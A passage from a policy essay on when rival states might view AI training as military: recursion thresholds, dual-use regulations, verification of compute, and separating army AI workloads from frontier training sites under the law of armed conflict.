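Hendrycks and colleagues propose intelligence recursion as the activity to deter. In their example, a developer builds an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and then makes 10,000 copies of it. Drawing the line at recursion follows from the reason for fear, since recursion might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. Hendrycks and Khoja say disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs were designing its successors without human involvement.

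It is much harder to say when a laboratory has crossed the line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* give unusually detailed figures on the company's own progress toward it.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
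| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than the researcher | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The company reported in its October securities filing that the share of code was over 90% for September. The other three rows rely on ratings by Claude models. The last row is also biased in Claude's favor, because Anthropic looked only at 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. People still chose most of the goals, but the table doesn't identify a day when assisted research became autonomous. A rival would get very different answers depending on which row it used.

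How close recursive self-improvement seems also depends on how the speedup from AI is measured. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on experiments, chips and data. Someone who counted lines of code could conclude that recursive self-improvement had almost begun, even if overall progress had sped up only modestly.

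The words "fully autonomous" in the definition of recursion make the line easy to avoid. A laboratory could let AI systems do 99% of the work and keep one engineer to approve each experiment. If the engineer never rejected one, the danger would be nearly the same, but the research would not be fully autonomous.

The definition can also cover trivial work. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 worth of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. This was close to autonomous AI research, yet no sensible government would attack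 a data center over it. A workable definition of recursion would also have to set a minimum scale and require that the work improve the next model, which brings back the problems of measuring compute and capability.

A leading state could also approach a recursion in the small steps that Abecassis described. But Delaney notes that an unclear line can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet must do to be shot down, and the uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly point out that laws with vague words such as "reasonable" still influence behavior.

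But a court can decide what was reasonable in a particular case, and no court could do this for a secret research program in a dispute between the United States and China. NATO can also see a jet on radar, but it could not see what share of a company's research was being led by AI.

### How existing rules divide dual-use activity

Governments have long needed to regulate things with both civilian and military uses. The table shows how some of their rules would treat the purely commercial run at South. The two arms-control treaties do not cover AI, so their entries are analogies.

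| Rule | What it depends on | Status | South's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Intent, with type and quantity as a check | In force since 1997 | Permitted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV | Peaceful purpose, with inspection of nuclear material | In force since 1970 | Peaceful, if inspectors had access |
| US military end-use rule | Use and user | In force | Not covered |
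| US rule on remote access to chips | Quantity and the user's headquarters | In force since November 19, 2026 | Covered only if the user is Chinese or from another listed country |
| US outbound investment rule | Intent or quantity | In force, with changes due by March 2027 | Covered if the company is Chinese and the run is large enough |
| EU AI Act | Exclusively military purpose, for the exemption | In force since 2024 | Civilian, but probably a "systemic risk" |

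The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. A water company may keep tonnes of chlorine because it needs that much to treat water, but a laboratory has no permitted use for tonnes of sarin. The criterion works because inspectors can compare the owner's stated purpose with the chemicals on site.

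The same test would work quite well for the type of training. If a company claimed to be making a chatbot but filled its reinforcement learning with problems about enemy air defenses, an inspector could reasonably doubt the claim. The test would work badly for the quantity of training, because a developer can always say that a better chatbot needs more computing.

**Nuclear energy.** Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the treaty permits activities with considerable military potential. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, much of it stored in Europe, and inspectors count 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Japan is not violating the treaty, because it has declared the material and accepts inspection. This precedent counts against the claim that future potential is enough to make an activity military,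 although the treaty can safely permit so much potential only because inspectors would probably notice if plutonium went missing.

**American trade rules.** The military end-use rule requires a license for certain exports if the exporter knows they are for a military use or user in China or another listed country. In May 2025 the Commerce Department applied similar reasoning to AI in a policy statement on chips for training models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes the statement, under which an exporter might need a license if it knew the trained model would serve military intelligence or a weapons of mass destruction program.

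The November 2026 rule goes further. The government had maintained since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Under the new rule, even if nobody has shown a military use, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another listed country.

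Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data center or across several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Colossus 2 has almost 1,500 times that capacity, and 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore covers clusters far too small for frontier training. It also covers running models, but exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online retailers.

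The government's reasoning comes close to the potential claim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the limits by saying that this much computing can produce models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", but it does not say that the customers plan such activities. A company that crosses the line, however, has to apply for a license. Because a false alarm delays an innocent company by a few months, officials can accept many more false alarms than a general choosing targets could.

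**American investment rules.** The outbound investment rule bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese AI companies. It applies if the company intends its system for military use or, regardless of intent, if training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Congress has given the program express authority in the COINS Act. According to Pillsbury, the Treasury may also add technologies that "enable military, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities".

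Both this rule and the one on remote access depend heavily on nationality. Under American law, the same training run would raise a security concern if a Chinese company carried it out but not if an American company did. This is normal for trade restrictions, but it means these rules cannot provide a neutral definition of military activity. If China adopted the same reasoning, it would treat every large American cluster as a security concern.

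The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever makes them. A system that also has civilian uses is not exempt. If South's company offered its model in Europe, the Act would apply, and a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk. The company would then have duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The threshold measures potential, but the Act treats that potential as a reason to regulate a civilian product. If an army took over the finished system for its exclusive use, the Act would no longer apply to it.

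### What a rival could check for itself

A government could announce any of these lines in advance, though it would struggle to define precisely the size of a lead or the start of a recursion. Checking whether someone has crossed a line is harder. Satellites can show how large a site is and roughly how much computing it could do, and public budgets show some government funding. But the company holds the information about how many operations a particular run used, what an unreleased model can do and how much of the research AI does. To judge the size of a lead, a rival would have to know the abilities of the other side's best secret model.

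Some researchers are trying to make this information available, mainly so that companies can slow down together. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work that such a slowdown should limit. They concede that counting everything an AI company does would meet all their requirements, but propose a narrower definition, partly so that companies can keep doing safety research. Where the boundary is unclear, they would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. That is sensible for a limit on computing, but it would be a terrible rule for choosing military targets because harmless work could be bombed.

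Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish the totals (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). In their example, research on new capabilities uses 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. They think companies could cheat the basic version of this logging system, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

This would be a great improvement on counting cooling towers, but 6% of a large company's computing is still a lot. If a company had as much computing as Colossus 2 and hid 6% of it, the hidden chips could perform about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed. An audit this accurate could show that a company had slowed down overall, but could not rule out one secret frontier run.

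Hendrycks and colleagues suggest two more intrusive methods. Chips could require permission before switching from inference to training or joining a larger network. An AI inspector could read the code on site and report only whether the facility was making a destabilizing model, without revealing trade secrets. They call the inspector speculative, and both sides would have to trust it. Both methods need the cooperation of the state under inspection.

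Without that cooperation, a rival can mainly check a site's size and any publicly disclosed government funding, neither of which shows whether a run is dangerous. Lines based on capability or recursion come closer to the danger, but to apply them a rival must rely on the developer's word or on spies. A rival that judged by size would treat Campus South, Campus North and a large shopping company's recommendation servers much the same.

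## What would separating defense workloads protect, and what would it leave exposed?

A rival that can see little more than a site's size will struggle to learn what a training run is for. But the government being watched can choose where its military's computing happens without needing a treaty, and the law of armed conflict already gives it a reason to separate that computing from civilian work.

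### The duty to separate

The law imposes duties on the defender, known as passive precautions, as well as on the attacker. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires a state, "to the maximum extent feasible", to move civilians away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take any other precautions civilians need. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, says that much less has been written about these duties than about the attacker's. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Just Security finds a similar duty in customary law and in the Pentagon's manual.

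Rule 121 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the duty to computers, so states should separate, compartmentalize or otherwise shield civilian data and systems from attack. In *Taking care against the computer*, McKenzie and Massingham point out that the drafters of Article 58 were thinking of tanks and soldiers, but see nothing in its wording that excludes a crowded computer network. They think the simplest way to comply is to keep military and civilian networks entirely separate, but accept that this is sometimes impossible because both use the same cables.

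A state can do little to separate defense workloads once an attack is under way, so Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, treats separation as a task for peacetime. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) suggests that states separate military from civilian infrastructure "physically or technically" where feasible. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation.

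Only physical separation helps against a missile. Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that cloud companies may use access controls and virtual separation to keep military data apart from civilian data while storing both on the same hardware. This may stop a hacker who has broken into a bank's account from reaching the army's files, but a drone strike on the shared hardware would destroy the data of both.

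The duty covers only what is feasible, and a state may take the success of its military operations into account. Israel has argued that large technology companies give it capabilities that its own data centers can't. That is a reasonable excuse for an army that needs many thousands of the best chips, but it is much less convincing for routine inference. Maven's work on the top-secret network needs about 230 H100s by the earlier estimate, and a company could put ten times that many in a separate building.

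### Separate from what?

Article 58 is about keeping military objects away from civilians, whereas workload separation keeps defense work away from frontier training, so a government could achieve one kind of separation while reducing the other.

Suppose Campus South trained the next model and also did all the company's work for the army, and the company then moved the army's work to Campus North. That would leave South with no defense work. But North also serves hospitals, while South had no such customers, so an enemy that wanted to stop the army's work would now have to attack a building that patients depend on. Given the purpose of Article 58, the move would be a mistake.

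A better destination would be a third site, the Depot, with a few thousand chips and the army as its only customer. South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center is similar, and holds sensitive military documents and operational plans. Just Security reports that North Korean attacks on the center in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. This is limited evidence that separation protects civilians, since hackers looking for war plans probably would not have disrupted civilian services anyway, but the center does show that an army can run a site like this.

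An army can use commercial technology on machines separate from civilian ones. Amazon, for example, makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon that can be sent to places with little infrastructure. If separate machines are impractical, Just Security suggests at least keeping military work out of data centers that hold health or banking data.

The Depot should also be in the army's own country. Israeli military intelligence reportedly stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft machines in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in October 2025. UNIDIR warns that an enemy might feel compelled to strike data centers in neutral states to deny an army its cloud services, which would widen the war.

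### Keeping military command running

Separation could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined satellites and communication systems that support both nuclear and conventional forces. A state might attack these systems only to win a conventional battle, but its enemy, unable to detect incoming missiles or communicate reliably with its own forces, could conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and act on that belief.

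Nobody has shown publicly that any state's nuclear command depends on a commercial AI cluster, so the parallel is imperfect. But armies do use commercial models to choose targets and sort intelligence. If a rival bombed South to delay the next model while an army's planning system was running there, the army would lose that system without warning. Its generals could not tell whether the rival wanted to stop a training run or to disrupt their planning before an invasion. Delaney similarly argues that an attack on AI infrastructure may look more escalatory than the attacker intended because the infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power.

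If the army's work is at the Depot, its commanders can still see what is happening after a strike on South and have more time to decide how to respond. This may be the best argument for separating the workloads, because it holds even if the rival fears the next model as much as before.

### Commercial data centers on army bases

The United States is partly moving in the opposite direction. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that in November 2026 the Army offered private companies 25-year leases on nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, with bids due by January 18, 2027. The Army prefers commercial data centers with their own power plants. It will also consider a power plant alone, but not a data center alone.

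By March the Army had chosen two companies to negotiate for sites at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. "AI is a strategic asset for the Army," said Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who called the data centers "a critical resource," according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Air Force was more restrained when it offered land on five bases in October 2025. Mesch (2025) reports in *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* that the leases were meant for commercial uses, though the Air Force might buy services from the data centers.

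Money may explain much of the leasing. DefenseScoop found that the Army planned in an earlier round to "maximize" its financial return from the land. The announcements describe commercial data centers in general, so some sites may never host frontier training. A lease also doesn't mean that the chips will run any defense workloads.

Even so, a company that trained a model on one of these bases would struggle to persuade a rival that the cluster was civilian. The rival's satellites would show it inside an army fence, and the rival could quote Driscoll. The leases also put civilian property closer to military objectives, the opposite of what Article 58 is meant to achieve.

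The power plants could expose a nearby training run to attack. Cook writes that a leased site must be able to restore power within an hour if the public grid fails and keep it on for at least 14 days. Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, describes this as a duty to keep the base itself running. That reading fits an earlier round in June, which sought private power plants to give key bases independent power (U.S. Army, *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*). If Udinmwen is right, an enemy could probably treat such a plant as a military objective in wartime. The enemy could then stop a training run next door by bombing the plant, without having to show that the cluster was military, although it would still have to weigh the harm to civilians.

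### What happens to the reasons for attacking South?

Suppose again that South trains the next model and also answers the army's requests. The army has a contract for the next model too. The company then moves all of the army's current work to the Depot.

| Reason to attack South | Before the move | After the move | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present military support | Strong in wartime | Disappears | Moves to the Depot |
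| Expected military use of the next model | Depends on the contract | Remains as long as the contract does | The Depot becomes more valuable once it runs the model |
| Feared shift in power | Depends on what the run may produce | Remains | Little change |
| Economic pressure | Modest | Shrinks slightly | North remains the better target |

**Present military support** is the only reason to attack South that disappears entirely. An enemy that wants to interrupt this month's supply planning gains nothing by bombing South after the move.

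**Expected military use** still applies after separation, because the contract covers what South produces, wherever the army later runs it. To remove this reason, the army would have to give up its claim to the next model. It could use older, finished models instead, but few governments would accept the military disadvantage during a war. At the pace of progress that Kinniment and colleagues measured, an army that stayed a year behind would have models that could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest models can.

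**The feared shift in power** doesn't depend on the army's current work. In the earlier model of preventive war, moving supply planning that uses a few hundred chips elsewhere changes neither *q*, the run's chance of success, nor *D*, how much success would reduce the rival's chance of winning a war.

**Economic pressure** was probably one of Ukraine's reasons for striking Yandex, but it was never a strong reason to attack South, which has no customers who would notice an outage. South was expensive to build, though, so an enemy could still attack it to hurt the company and its creditors. The army's payments for its current work now depend on the Depot, so South matters slightly less to the company's income.

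### Copied weights and requisitioned chips

The distance between South and the Depot also matters less for software than it would for tanks. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry to the Depot in under three minutes. The company can therefore keep training and defense work apart for months and still hand over the result within minutes.

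The transfer weakens the legal case for attacking South only if South stops updating the army's copy. The company would therefore have to deliver the model once and leave later adaptation to the Depot, which would need more chips.

Better security would not solve this problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes model weights as priority targets for foreign intelligence services, and the experts consulted for it ranked tamper-proof hardware for protecting weights among the ten most important projects in AI security. Such hardware might stop a thief from copying South's model, but it would not stop the owner from giving the model to the army, which is what the rival fears.

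The government could also take the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law that lets the president put national security orders ahead of a company's other business, as a way to direct AI chips into a government project. The president could use the same law to make South work for the army. Judging by how long Grok took to reach classified networks, the change might be slow in peacetime, but a government losing a war would probably bypass the usual approvals.

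This power does not by itself make South a military objective, but it limits what the government can credibly promise a rival. The government could pass a law against requisitioning training clusters, but a later legislature could repeal it as soon as a war began. Fearon's commitment problem applies here too, because the promise is least reliable when the rival most needs it.

### Is South "just as" targetable?

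Moving defense work off the training site usually makes the site less targetable under the law of armed conflict, though someone who accepts the potential claim might disagree. Before the move, an enemy could point to the army's work as a present military use, although Zhou notes that not every such use makes infrastructure a military objective. After the move, South is a civilian object unless the army has a contract for the next model, and even then the enemy's argument is weaker than before.

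This protection works only if the enemy knows about the move and cares about the law. Iran struck Amazon's sites on little more than suspicion. McKenzie and Massingham propose digital markings, like a red cross on a hospital roof, so that hostile software could recognize a protected system. South could carry such a marking, but it would help only if the enemy believed it. The government could also announce where the army's servers had gone, which would help to protect South but would also reveal the Depot's location to the enemy.

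In peacetime, moving defense workloads out of South makes almost no legal difference. A rival needs a right of self-defense before it can lawfully bomb anything in another country, and that right doesn't depend on whether an army plans its supply routes at South.

"Just as" is therefore about right for a rival whose only motive is fear of the next model, but badly wrong for an enemy in the middle of a war, which mostly wants to weaken the army it is fighting. The phrase also doesn't distinguish between whether an enemy is permitted to attack a site and whether it wants to. Separating defense workloads can do a lot to affect whether an attack is permitted, but little to change whether the enemy wants to carry it out.

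### A cleaner target

Separation might even make a strike on South more tempting. Moving the army's work out of South removes the benefit an attacker would get from cutting off that work, but it also changes the total harm the attacker expects to suffer for attacking, including retaliation and condemnation. If that expected harm falls by more than the lost benefit, South becomes a more attractive target.

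In a war, this probably won't happen. *M* is large, because the army needs its planning system every day, and *K* may even rise because South is now a civilian object. But a peacetime rival may have no interest in the army's supply routes, so *M* could be close to zero and even a small fall in *K* would be enough. *K* probably does fall, because a strike that leaves military command working is less likely to start a wider war and is therefore less risky for the attacker.

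Delaney openly accepts this tradeoff. For readers who prefer mutual sabotage threats to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney recommends building data centers away from critical military and civilian infrastructure so that rivals can sabotage them "with less loss of life and lower escalation risk". A reader who wants to prevent sabotage altogether could use the same reasoning to argue against the recommendation.

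A government might try to restore the lost deterrence by promising severe retaliation for any attack on South. Delaney lists this as an option for those who would prefer that the United States race. Gekker and colleagues' experts also put a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first among their most important priorities. But promising to defend a commercial campus like a missile base gives a rival another reason to see the campus as a military site.

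It could also leave the army's or the hospitals' servers at South, hoping that a rival would hesitate to hit them. That would be an awful policy, because it would still leave room for a misunderstanding about military command and would risk patients' lives to protect a company's chips. Using civilian services this way would also be very hard to reconcile with the duty to protect them.

### Reducing the fear itself

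If the rival mainly fears what South will produce, the owner has to change the run, what the rival knows about it, or who benefits from it.

**Limits on what is trained** address the fear most directly. In the earlier example of preventive war, a limit that kept the run's chance of success below about 26% would remove the motive for war, even if no servers were moved.

The owner would have to prove that South was staying within the limit and that nobody was breaking it elsewhere. A perfect record at South would not help much if the company could continue the run at North or the government could start one in secret. The limit would also have to capture what is dangerous, and no single measure of compute or capability does that well.

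Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary limits would last, because armies want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking. They have more faith in limits that rivals can enforce, and mention joint off-switches as one possibility. If China could stop South's run itself, it would depend much less on American promises. An American president seems unlikely to agree to that, but might more easily accept a switch that stopped both countries' runs at once. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to restrict its own AI development in return for an American slowdown.

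**Inspections** would help rivals tell destabilizing projects from ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments. At North, inspectors would have to verify that the chips were only running finished models. At South, they would have to verify that the run was not a bid for superintelligence or a weapon, without taking the company's methods.

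North would gain more from this than South. An honest inspection of North would show a rival that there was little to fear, while one of South could confirm the rival's fear and perhaps reveal when the run would finish.

Workload separation could make inspections easier, though. Any training is suspicious at a site that is only supposed to run finished models, but at a site that does some of everything, inspectors have to understand every job before they can tell whether one breaks the rules. Separation may therefore reassure a rival more as part of an inspection agreement than on its own.

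**Shared access to results** would reduce the shift in power, *D*, even if the run succeeded. If *q* is 0.5 in the same example, the rival prefers war when *D* is 0.3. Halving *D* to 0.15 lowers *qD* to 0.075, just below the threshold of 0.078. The owner would only have to keep the gap small enough that waiting was better for the rival than fighting, even if the two countries remained unequal.

The effect on the military balance would depend heavily on what the owner shared. New medicines or better weather forecasts would be welcome but would change the balance little. Sharing the model's weights would do more, but it would also give the rival whatever hacking skills the model had, and a rival with far fewer chips could not run nearly as many copies. The owner would have to prove that it was sharing promptly, that it had no better model in reserve, and that the rival could use what it received.

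The failure of the Baruch Plan gives some reason for doubt. The United States proposed the plan in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a similar international consortium for AI, but say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project. A rival offered a place in such a consortium would probably ask whether the leader would give up its own advantage first or only after everyone else had agreed to the controls.

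**Remote siting** would protect people near the cluster more than the cluster itself. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it by analogy with the Cold War practice of putting missile silos far from cities, which kept the cities out of the line of fire but left the silos as targets. The owner could easily prove that South has no town or hospital nearby, because a satellite photograph can show that, though it can't show anything about the model.

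The bases now on offer would provide only part of this benefit. According to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*, most of the sites the armed forces have proposed are remote, including those in Utah and Alaska. An attack on a cluster there might kill few civilians, but it would also be an attack on an American military base, which a president would find much harder to treat as a dispute about a training run.
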